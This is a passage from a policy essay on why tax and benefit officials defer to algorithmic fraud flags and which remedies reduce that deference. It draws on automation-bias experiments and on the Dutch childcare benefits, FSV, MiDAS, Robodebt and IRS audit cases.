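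Finally, people with experience of tax appeals would grade the auditors' written reasons without knowing which explanation each auditor had seen. They could check whether the reasons apply the law, cite evidence other than the flag, and address facts that favour the taxpayer. The grades for wrong decisions would be especially informative, because precedents that help auditors justify decisions should make wrong ones harder to defend convincingly. If the reasons for wrong decisions became more convincing as well, the precedents would be making deference to the model look reasoned.

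## Why officials defer to flags, and what reduces it

Reviewers of tax-fraud flags do most of their good by clearing wrong ones, because wrong flags far outnumber right ones. In the earlier example, the model raised 8,000 right flags and 49,500 wrong ones. Suppose reviewers uphold 95% of the right flags, which is 7,600, and clear a share *c* of the wrong ones. Then:

share of upheld flags that are right = 7,600 / (7,600 + 49,500 × (1 − *c*))

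| Wrong flags cleared | Wrong flags upheld | Share of upheld flags that are right | Share of all flags overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49,500 | 13% | 1% |
| 30% | 34,650 | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 19,800 | 28% | 52% |
| 90% | 4,950 | 61% | 78% |
| 99% | 495 | 94% | 86% |

If reviewers work through all 57,500 flagged cases and clear 30% of the wrong flags, the share of flags that are right rises only from 14% to 18%. Clearing 90% of the wrong flags would raise it to 61%. If reviewers cleared 30% of the wrong flags and upheld all 8,000 right ones, the share would be 19%.

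Reviewers who do the job that well disagree with nearly four in five of the model's flags. A manager who does not know how often the flags are wrong might conclude that the reviewers are at fault.

### Following advice that the evidence contradicts

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulators. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid sometimes erred and that their gauges and map never did. Six times, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. On average, these students followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter followed all six.

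Students with the aid also missed, on average, 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The tax equivalent of such an event is a fraudulent return that no model flags. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events and students without it to about 84.

These students could have caught each wrong recommendation by looking at another part of the screen, whereas an auditor may wait weeks for a taxpayer's records. But the aid was right 94% of the time, so following it was a sensible habit, though it occasionally led to errors. The same habit makes little sense when only 14% of flags are right. Auditors can adjust to that figure only if the authority calculates it and tells them.

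Experienced professionals seem to defer to automated advice less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. They found that wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%, and they cite rates of 6% to 11% from other medical fields. Experts with more professional experience relied on the system less, so an agency that has just lost many of its veterans may be more prone to deference.

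### Time and targets

In *Bias in the Loop*, an article on anti-fraud work in US agencies, Ugale (2026) says that people deciding under pressure predictably rely too much on risk scores. The experimental evidence on time pressure is more mixed.

Researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice, which compares a person's first estimate *I*, the advice *A* and the final estimate *F*:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

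If an auditor first estimates the chance of fraud at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 70%, and settles on 45%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the auditor adopted it entirely.

In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model of the same idea, the AI system's estimate influenced the experts' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimate did, and its influence grew when time was short. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often under time pressure, but when it did overturn them, the final answers were further from the truth than without that pressure. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes another experiment, in which half of 485 people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They got fewer right and still relied heavily on an AI assistant.

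In a tax office, a shortage of time prevents auditors from collecting evidence at all, an effect these experiments could not reproduce. Suppose a proper check takes ten hours, including the correspondence, and an auditor works 1,650 hours a year. Reviewing 57,500 flags would take about 350 auditors. An authority with 70 auditors would have two hours for each flag, which is enough to read the return and the model explanation but probably not the invoices. Even an unbiased auditor would have little besides the flag to base a decision on.

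The effect of a target depends on what it counts. Because no-change audits tend to close sooner, a target for closed cases could push auditors towards clearing people. A target for additional tax would push them the other way. A 1998 US law forbids the IRS to judge employees by enforcement results or to set quotas for those results. Other authorities may have no such rule, and auditors can feel the pressure even without a formal quota.

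### Which mistake costs the auditor more

Deference does not require any faith in the model. Let *m* be what an auditor personally stands to lose by clearing a fraudster, and *h* what the same auditor stands to lose by pursuing an honest taxpayer. If *p* is the chance that the flag is right, an auditor who looks only to self-protection will pursue the case when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, that is, when

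*p* > *h* / (*h* + *m*)

If clearing a fraudster and pursuing an honest taxpayer are equally bad for the auditor, the threshold for pursuing a flag is a 50% chance of fraud. If clearing a fraudster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. Since 14% of the flags in the example are right, an auditor with no other information would then pursue every flag, even while correctly believing that most are wrong.

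The ratio of nine is invented, but clearing a fraudster would probably be worse for an auditor than pursuing an honest taxpayer. The fraudster may later turn up in a criminal case, with the auditor's name on the file. When an honest taxpayer pays a disputed bill just to end the matter, there is no record of a mistake, and the taxpayer bears most of the burden.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers argue that when the evidence for two kinds of case overlaps, intelligence analysts will make errors however much pressure they are under, and blame can only change which errors they make. Analysts of equal skill will raise very different numbers of false alarms if they expect blame for different things. Likewise, if a tax authority punishes only missed fraud, its auditors will clear fewer honest people, however good they are at telling honest taxpayers from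 fraudulent ones.

### A decision that is easy to defend

An auditor who upholds a wrong flag makes the same mistake as the model, while one who clears a correct flag makes the mistake alone and against advice. Tetlock and Mellers cite a similar pattern among mutual fund managers, who keep their choices close to one another's, reasoning that they can't all be fired.

There is some evidence that shared responsibility makes people check less. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong recommendations. The correlation was strong (0.66), but the students answered the questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

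A precedent gives the auditor more support for accepting a flag, because the file can show both that the model raised it and that a colleague reached the same conclusion in a similar case. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn that explanations can create an illusion of accountability, in which a decision looks well explained but nobody has examined the real reasons for it. One common fault they list is cherry-picking, where an explanation highlights the supporting evidence and ignores the rest. The plain AF-CBA text for the VAT claim comes close to this because it cites claim A and leaves out claim C, though nobody set out to hide anything.

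### Advice that fits a stereotype

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily when the advice fits a stereotype, a tendency they call selective adherence. In their first experiment, 605 people in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm and others were told it came from a human expert. The participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in that sense.

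The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which took place shortly before the experiment, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but one survey cannot show whether such alertness lasts or whether officials behave the same way with a queue of real cases.

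Skitka's students followed a machine even when their instruments contradicted it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared machines with human experts and found that machines received no more deference. A precedent carries the authority of a colleague's decision, so auditors may defer to it as readily as to the score. They may also defer selectively, accepting a weak precedent against a newly registered business whose owner has a foreign name but questioning the same precedent when the owner seems familiar. A tax authority could test for this by giving auditors files that differ only in the owner's name.

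### Officials who ignore good advice

Officials can also misuse recommendations by overriding them. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot in which an inspections department tried two algorithms for choosing restaurants to inspect. Both predicted violations much better than the inspectors did, but the department's decisions did not improve because inspectors often overrode the recommendations.

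In an earlier draft under the same title, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) reported that the restaurants the algorithms picked had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors picked, but the inspectors were half as likely to visit them. The inspectors' choices neither reduced travel nor uncovered more serious violations. They probably did not ignore the recommendations out of dislike for algorithms, since the department had not told them where the recommendations came from. They seem to have trusted their own rules of thumb.

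Human discretion also did badly, on average, in US bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) had tax inspectors in Senegal choose half of the country's annual audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm choose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose, and those audits detected 47% less evasion. The researchers attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data, though inspectors may have put less effort into cases they had not picked. The researchers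 estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

*Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) reports the opposite result for property tax in Dakar, Senegal, where a fully rule-based valuation did better than hybrid methods that left officials some discretion. A likely reason is that a building's value depends largely on features anyone can record, whereas tax evaders try to hide their evasion. Fraud flags have more in common with audit selection, so there is a good case for keeping the auditor's discretion. But a remedy that only makes auditors overrule more flags could make their decisions worse if the flags they overrule are correct.

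### Does being held to account help?

In another study with students and an automated aid, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that automation bias fell when they held students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The effect was harder to produce with professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. Perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

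Accountability may help most when the advice is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students picked out targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when they were accountable for their performance. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that pressure to perform well improved people's decisions with AI advice, while explanations increased over-reliance.

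Money and quick feedback had a larger effect in an experiment with 450 people that PsyPost describes. When participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediately learned whether each answer was right, the rate at which they rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. Because the experiment changed both things at once, we can't tell which one mattered. If tax reviewers improved by as much, 10,890 fewer honest people would be pursued, but 79% of upheld flags would still be wrong, down from 84%.

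Auditors cannot get such feedback on real cases. The tax authority discovers that a flag was wrongly upheld only if the taxpayer appeals and wins, which may take years, and it seldom learns that a taxpayer it cleared had committed fraud. This limits what it can hold auditors accountable for.

Tetlock and Mellers distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for whether they were right, from process accountability, where they answer for how they reached their decision. People can game outcome accountability. Managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on steady earnings growth, shifted the timing of shipments to make growth look steady. An auditor whose pay or promotion depended on winning appeals could choose easy cases and settle the rest. Process accountability is fairer when the truth is hard to know, but it can become a ritual in which staff work to look rigorous.

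*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly distinguishes between the outcome of relying on AI and the strategy behind it. Suppose one auditor upholds a wrong flag because the taxpayer could not find the purchase invoices until the appeal, and another upholds a correct flag after a glance at the score. The second auditor reached the right outcome by luck, while the first used the better strategy, because the evidence available at the time supported the flag.

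For tax-fraud flags, the authority would therefore do better to ask auditors mainly about process: which records they requested, what innocent explanation they considered, and what in this taxpayer's own file supports the decision. A cited precedent should not count as an answer to the last question, because the software can supply one without the auditor examining the file.

### Warnings, training and second readers

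Skitka's second experiment compared several inexpensive remedies. It used 144 students, working alone or in pairs, and six wrong recommendations from the aid.

Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation had no effect. Students who were told in training that they *could* check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations. Those who were told that they *must* check it followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, who were also told that people tend to over-rely on such aids, which errors this causes and how to prevent them, followed 2.59.

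If that training worked equally well on tax reviewers, they would clear 57% of wrong flags instead of 36%, and the share of upheld flags that are right would rise from 19% to 26%. An hour of training costs little, so it is good value even if the effect on professionals is smaller. The result also suggests that an instruction under a precedent to check its relevance will achieve little. Showing auditors worked cases in which a precedent pointed to the wrong decision, such as the claim from the new exporter, would be closer to what helped the students.

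Having a second person present did not help Skitka's students either, though in theory it should. Suppose a first reviewer upholds 95% of right flags and clears 30% of wrong ones, and a second reviewer independently does the same with whatever the first upheld. The two would clear 51% of the wrong flags and uphold 90% of the right ones. The share of upheld flags that are right would rise from 18% to 23%, but the second round would require 42,250 more reviews and wrongly clear 380 more frauds.

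That calculation assumes that the two readers judge independently. In the experiment, both partners saw the same recommendation, and the second also had multiplication problems to work on. A manager who countersigns an auditor's decision is in much the same position, with the flag on the first page and other work waiting. A second reading would be more likely to help if the reader received the taxpayer's records without the score, the precedents or the first auditor's conclusion. An authority that cannot do this for every case could reserve it for accusations of fraud.

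### Changing what the auditor sees, and when

Auditors could also record a provisional decision before they see the score. This might not be enough, because the experts in the pathology experiment gave the AI system's figure nearly as much weight as estimates they had already made themselves. They had made those estimates two weeks earlier, though, and might have held more firmly to a judgement they had written down a minute before. Even if the score still sways auditors, the authority would have a record of each change of mind and could later count how many were for the worse.

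This takes a few minutes per case. An auditor who reviews only flagged returns still knows that the model suspected each one, even without seeing a score. Mixing in some unflagged returns would hide this but add work. Auditors should see precedents at the same late stage as the score. An auditor who has already written down what would clear the claim can more easily notice if a precedent does not address that point.

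Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they make advice easier to check, and *In Search of Verifiability* argues that they rarely help otherwise. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if checking became easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

Giving reviewers more detail is not enough to reduce deference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people accepted correct AI advice 67.8% of the time with the simplest display and 77.4% with the richest. They rejected wrong advice 43.8% of the time with the simplest display and 35.4% with the richest, though the study did not detect a reliable difference between these two rates. If tax reviewers upheld right flags and cleared wrong ones at these rates, the richer display would lead them to uphold more flags, but 16% of the upheld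 flags would be right with either display.

A precedent that consists of four numbers and the word "fraud" adds detail without making anything easier to check. A note of which document settled the earlier case would make it more useful. If the record of claim E showed that an auditor cleared it after reading export papers, the auditor on the new claim would know to ask for export papers. Somebody has to write that note when each case closes, and it may be too late to add notes to old cases.

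The best-measured change to the display is showing evidence against the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI system's answer might be wrong. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one task it left high-trust users worse off than showing none, perhaps because people stop reading explanations that always appear.

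For precedents, the equivalent is to show the best cleared case beside the best fraud case. The auditor on the VAT claim would see C next to A, and would have to say why the new claim resembles one more than the other. AF-CBA already searches for such counterexamples, so this requires no extra computation. But if both cases appear on every screen, auditors may learn to skip the cleared one. An authority could instead show it only when an auditor is about to uphold a flag without having requested any records. This is a rough sign of high trust, and the case system can detect it.

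This works only if the case base contains enough cleared cases. If auditors have upheld nearly every flag, the program will have no close counterexample to show, and the auditor may take its absence as further support for the flag.

### Testing reviewers and tracking their decisions

A tax authority normally cannot observe what share of wrong flags its reviewers clear, which is the most important number in the table at the start. It could measure this share by planting flags it knows to be wrong. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The authority could take returns that random audits found to be correct, flag them, and place them in the queue with the taxpayer's records already in the file, so that nobody has to contact the taxpayer again.

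With 100 planted flags and a true clearing rate of 30%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. That many flags would be enough to judge an office but far too many to give each auditor. Planted cases also take time away from real ones, but they would give auditors prompt feedback that real cases cannot. Feedback was part of what doubled the rejection of faulty advice in the experiment with 450 people.

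Before putting explanations by precedent into general use, a tax authority could also use planted flags to measure directly how much the precedents add to deference. It could attach a precedent that forces "fraud" to a random selection of these flags and no precedent to the rest, then compare how often officials clear each group.

Tracking how often auditors overrule the model takes less work, since the case system already holds the data, but the rate alone is easy to misread. Good reviewers would overrule 78% of the flags in the example, but the same rate would be alarming if the model's flags were mostly right. Setting a target for the rate would make things worse, because auditors could meet it by overruling the model at random, as most of the bail judges in effect did.

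The authority needs to know whether the auditor or the model is right when they disagree. The blind re-examination that would catch wrong labels in the case base can also show this, if the sample includes both upheld and overruled flags. If some auditors resemble the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm, the authority could send them the cases where precedents conflict. Auditors who overrule a flag should also record which precedent they rejected and which fact made the difference. The case base would then gain a cleared case with a reason attached, and the next auditor to see that precedent would also see the objection to it.

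## Tax and benefit cases in which human review failed

An authority that used planted flags and blind re-examination would learn early if its reviewers were upholding wrong flags. The agencies below learned of their errors years later, from ombudsmen, journalists, courts and the people they had accused. Several of the cases concern benefits but are connected to tax, because the Dutch tax authority also pays benefits and an Australian benefits agency worked from tax data.

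### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Netherlands reimburses part of what working parents spend on childcare, up to 96% for households on low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement after the year ends, so families often have to repay some of the money. Paying before checking also makes fraud easier. One criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names, which strengthened an existing political push for tougher controls.

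In 2013 the tax authority began using a model to estimate the risk that an application was incorrect. The most detailed account of it is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator. The model learned from past applications labelled correct or incorrect. It compared new ones with them on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the closer its score came to 1. Each month, the 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials. (The benefits office also described a slightly different rule, under which officials checked nearly everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below it.)

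The official saw the application but not the indicators behind the score. The tax authority told the regulator that the person handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being one raised the score, though the head of the benefits office said it could not produce a high score by itself. The indicator's use is documented from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it dated from 2013. The authority dropped it when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications.

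The tax authority might withhold the money while the official asked the parent for documents, and the official could then release all or part of it. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official could also label the parent a fraudster, however small the mistake. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer, and the official could not have told them why the model had flagged them.

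### What the model did and what the law did

Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Much of the financial damage came from rules that applied once an official found a fault, regardless of what prompted the search.

The tax authority reclaimed a parent's entire childcare benefit if the childcare contract lacked a signature or the parent paid their own share late or incompletely. Suppose a parent had childcare costs of €20,000, received €18,000 in benefits and paid €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. The tax authority would have reclaimed all €18,000, whereas under a proportionate rule it would have reclaimed only €450, the benefit on the €500 in unpaid costs. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

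If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster, a debt above €3,000 led by default to a finding of intent or gross negligence. Nobody checked whether the finding was true, and parents who received it could not repay in instalments. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as it could.

A rough count also suggests that the model played a limited part. If officials reviewed 100 high-scoring applications a month, they reviewed 8,400 between 2013 and 2019. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if each application came from a different wronged family, those reviews would account for only a fifth of the parents. The true share is uncertain, because officials may have reviewed more than 100 applications in some months and not everyone who came forward was a victim.

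Officials also chose people to investigate without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality, at most about 2.5% of whom had been part of the alert. The officials were supposed to be a check on the system, but in this case they themselves discriminated.

An official who knew why the model had picked an application could have questioned the flag, but would still have had to apply the all-or-nothing rule if they found an unsigned contract.

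### How the childcare cases came to light

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. The same year, an informant told the data protection regulator that the benefits office was recording the second nationalities of Dutch parents. The tax authority replied in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the authority's answers had been partly wrong and partly incomplete.

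A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry examined fraud policy more widely. Its 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, found that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people.

The families suffered the worst consequences, including debt, eviction and divorce. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and had paid 19,000 parents by June 2021. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for decisions on losses above €30,000.

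Officials faced few personal consequences. Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, and no official is known to have been convicted since. In November 2021, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) fined the finance minister for the way the benefits office had used nationality. The fine was €2.75 million, according to the trade publication Computable. The minister was liable as head of the ministry, so the fine was paid with public money.

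The use of such models is still disputed. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### The FSV blacklist

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority also kept a database of suspicions called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021) reported 542,284 entries on at least 244,273 people. About 87% of the entries concerned taxes and 10% benefits.

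Some entries came from rules that picked out unusual tax returns, and others from the police or anonymous tips. Staff could also record an entry when a municipality asked the tax authority for information about someone on welfare. About 1,500 entries were for people registered as victims of fraud.

An official who looked someone up saw a free-text note and a few fields, including a box marked "fraud". The box was ticked in about 181,000 entries in the largest table, or 46.9% of them. For a time, staff in the department for individual taxpayers ticked it for every return they loaded in bulk. One of them explained that about 80% of the returns they handled had needed correcting, but conceded that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraudulent.

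When an official entered a new suspicion, FSV showed how often the person already appeared in it. According to an internal document, one tip counted for nothing, but two could be a reason to investigate. The earlier tip might already have proved false, however. The departments for individuals and small businesses generally did not record the results of their investigations in FSV, so a suspicion remained even after an official had cleared the person.

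Officials could have prevented this by filling in the fields FSV had for some outcomes, but they seldom did. Only senior staff could delete most kinds of entry, and deleting an entry only hid it. About 100,000 entries came from older systems, and nobody could reconstruct why the people named in them were on the list.

Staff in the benefits office also used the suspicions recorded in FSV when deciding whether to allow payment in instalments or impose a penalty, and three models for checking VAT returns counted a listing in FSV as a risk. In 2013 the tax authority also used FSV to supply initial data for the benefits risk model, so contaminated labels could pass from FSV into the model.

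Most people listed in FSV did not know it, even when an entry led the tax authority to question them. An internal privacy check found problems in April 2018, and a fuller assessment in November 2019 concluded that the authority should replace the system. The authority switched it off in February 2020, after journalists asked about it.

The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €3.7 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), or about €15 for each person listed. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* divides the fine among six violations, including €1 million for having no legal basis and €750,000 for incorrect and obsolete information. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the regulator imposed the fine because it had found years of carelessness and a discriminatory way of working, and it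 held the tax authority, the ministry's senior officials and the minister responsible.

The government later accepted that the tax authority should never have used FSV (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2023). Closing it also had a drawback because, according to later advice from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the tax authority almost stopped using tips about possible tax violations, including any that were sound.

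### Michigan's findings with and without investigators

Michigan's unemployment agency issued some fraud findings by computer alone and referred others to an investigator. This allows a rare comparison, not possible in either Dutch case, of how much difference a human reviewer makes.

The agency's system, MiDAS, operated without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, according to Government Technology. It compared the earnings reported by claimants and their employers. Northern Express (2025) describes a part-time worker whose employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer had reported what she actually earned each week. MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud, and the state took her income tax refund. She had received $2,000 in benefits, and the penalty for fraud could be four times the disputed amount.

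Michigan first re-examined some of the computer's fraud findings in 2016 and found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the full results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
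|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

If investigators had also handled the first group and achieved the same rate, there would have been about 16,500 fewer wrong findings. This estimate probably overstates the reduction they would have achieved, because the agency did not divide the cases at random, and those it referred to investigators may have had stronger evidence of fraud to begin with. The table also leaves out 4,955 cases that claimants had resolved on appeal. A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing, since most of these people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

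The investigators' 44% is still a very high error rate. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), an interim account of the cases with staff involvement, helps explain it. The agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 findings it had reviewed by then, 72% of them because it had averaged wages over a whole quarter.

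Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. Spread evenly over the quarter, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person seems to have hidden $500 in every week of the claim. A staff member who accepts this average will repeat the computer's mistaken finding of fraud.

Averaging accounted for the reversal of about 4,950 findings, or 34% of those reviewed, while all other reasons together accounted for 13%. Correcting the averaging rule might therefore have prevented far more wrong findings than better individual judgement would have. Some of these reversals may have benefited people who had committed fraud, though, because the agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to obtain.

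In another 15% of the reversals, or about 1,000 cases, the agency reached the claimant and obtained information it had not had before.

The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a court settlement made the change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The agency promised refunds of more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. According to Bridge Michigan, it also awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The official who took over the agency in 2017 said she wanted to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit".

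### Robodebt

The Australian government used faulty arithmetic in Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight. The benefits agency took their annual earnings from the tax office, divided them evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with these reports. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and lived on benefits in the second half seemed to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. This method could produce a false debt even when the tax office's figure was accurate.

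Staff used to investigate such a mismatch before claiming a debt, often by obtaining pay records from the employer. Robodebt largely removed that step and left recipients to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If a recipient did not reply, the system could raise a debt without any official examining the case. Officials who answered the phone could enter new pay details but could not change the method.

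In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2023 a royal commission found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. The government had claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* notes that many of them were already vulnerable. The government agreed to give refunds, cancel debts and pay compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

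### Black taxpayers and IRS audits

In the United States, the problem lay in who faced an audit, even where the auditor decided each case correctly. The IRS does not record race, so neither its models nor its auditors have that information. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues estimated it. They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to calculate *b*, the probability that the taxpayer was Black. With *a* = 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, one estimate of the audit rate for Black taxpayers is:

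audit rate = Σ *ba* / Σ *b*

In calculating the audit rates, a person with a *b* of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black taxpayer. This method tends to understate the gap, so the researchers combined it with one that tends to overstate it. They concluded that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

Most of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. The IRS conducts most audits of these claims by mail. The examiner reviews the return and any documents the taxpayer sends, then can allow or deny the credit. The examiner does not choose whom to audit.

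The researchers also simulated other ways of choosing returns. A program designed to find the most unreported tax did not select Black taxpayers at higher rates. The rates rose when the program was designed to focus on wrongly claimed credits or to minimise audits that found no change in the tax owed. An authority that only tries to make more of its flags correct could therefore make its selection less equal.

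In May 2023 the IRS commissioner told Congress that the agency's own early research supported the finding. That September the agency said it would substantially reduce its audits by mail of this credit and several others. The change should reduce audits of Black taxpayers, but a disparity could persist among the remaining audits.

### What a reviewer cannot see in one file

Even perfect review would not have exposed the disparity. Suppose group A files 900,000 returns and group B files 100,000, and 5% of the returns in each group are wrong. A model flags 1% of group A's returns (9,000) and 4% of group B's (4,000). Half the flags in each group are right.

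An auditor with 65 of these cases would have about 45 from group A and 20 from group B. The auditor judges all 65 correctly and clears the same share of each group. People in group B were still four times as likely to be audited, though their returns were no more likely to be wrong. The auditor cannot calculate this disparity from the 65 files because they include only people the model flagged.

To find the disparity, somebody has to compare the number of flags with the number of returns in each group. If the authority does not record each taxpayer's group, it has to estimate the group, as Elzayn and colleagues did.

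Bias can also depend on combinations of facts. Rotterdam used a model with 315 features to help choose which welfare recipients to re-examine, and in 2019 it prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations. Staff were supposed to filter its suggestions, but journalists who obtained the code and training data found that the model was biased against vulnerable groups such as single mothers. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, point out that checking even two features at a time would mean examining at least 49,455 combinations. The category of single mothers involved about five features.

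The same limit applies to errors in a rule. One claimant whose wages do not match the average looks suspicious, but thousands of claimants with the same mismatch suggest that something is wrong with the average. To find the error, a Michigan investigator who saw only one file would have had to question a method that the whole agency used.

Reviewing many files together does not guarantee fairness. Dutch officials listed every applicant of Ghanaian nationality to look for suspects. An authority needs the same kind of list to check for unequal treatment, but should keep it from the staff who select cases.

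### Would precedents have helped?

Błażej Kuźniacki, a tax scholar, argues in AIhub's *Błażej Kuźniacki on why we need transparency around AI in tax* (2023) that tax authorities cannot effectively justify decisions they cannot explain. On that view, any explanation would have been better than the unexplained selections that Dutch officials received. Buszydlik and colleagues, who are more sceptical, identified five hazards in the Rotterdam system and concluded that even ideal explanations could reasonably reduce only two: staff misreading the model's results, and people struggling to complain about them. Explanations could not fix poor data, make the city tell people how it had selected them, or stop it from repeatedly investigating people it had already cleared.

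In the case of the Dutch childcare model, precedents would probably have brought the discrimination to light sooner but done little to reduce the debts. An official or the parent's lawyer could have objected on reading that an application resembled an earlier incorrect one partly because neither parent was Dutch. But the earlier case would also have shown the tax authority reclaiming the entire benefit over a missing signature. Officials would have seen that as the normal outcome, and citing it would have made the harsh rule look like equal treatment.

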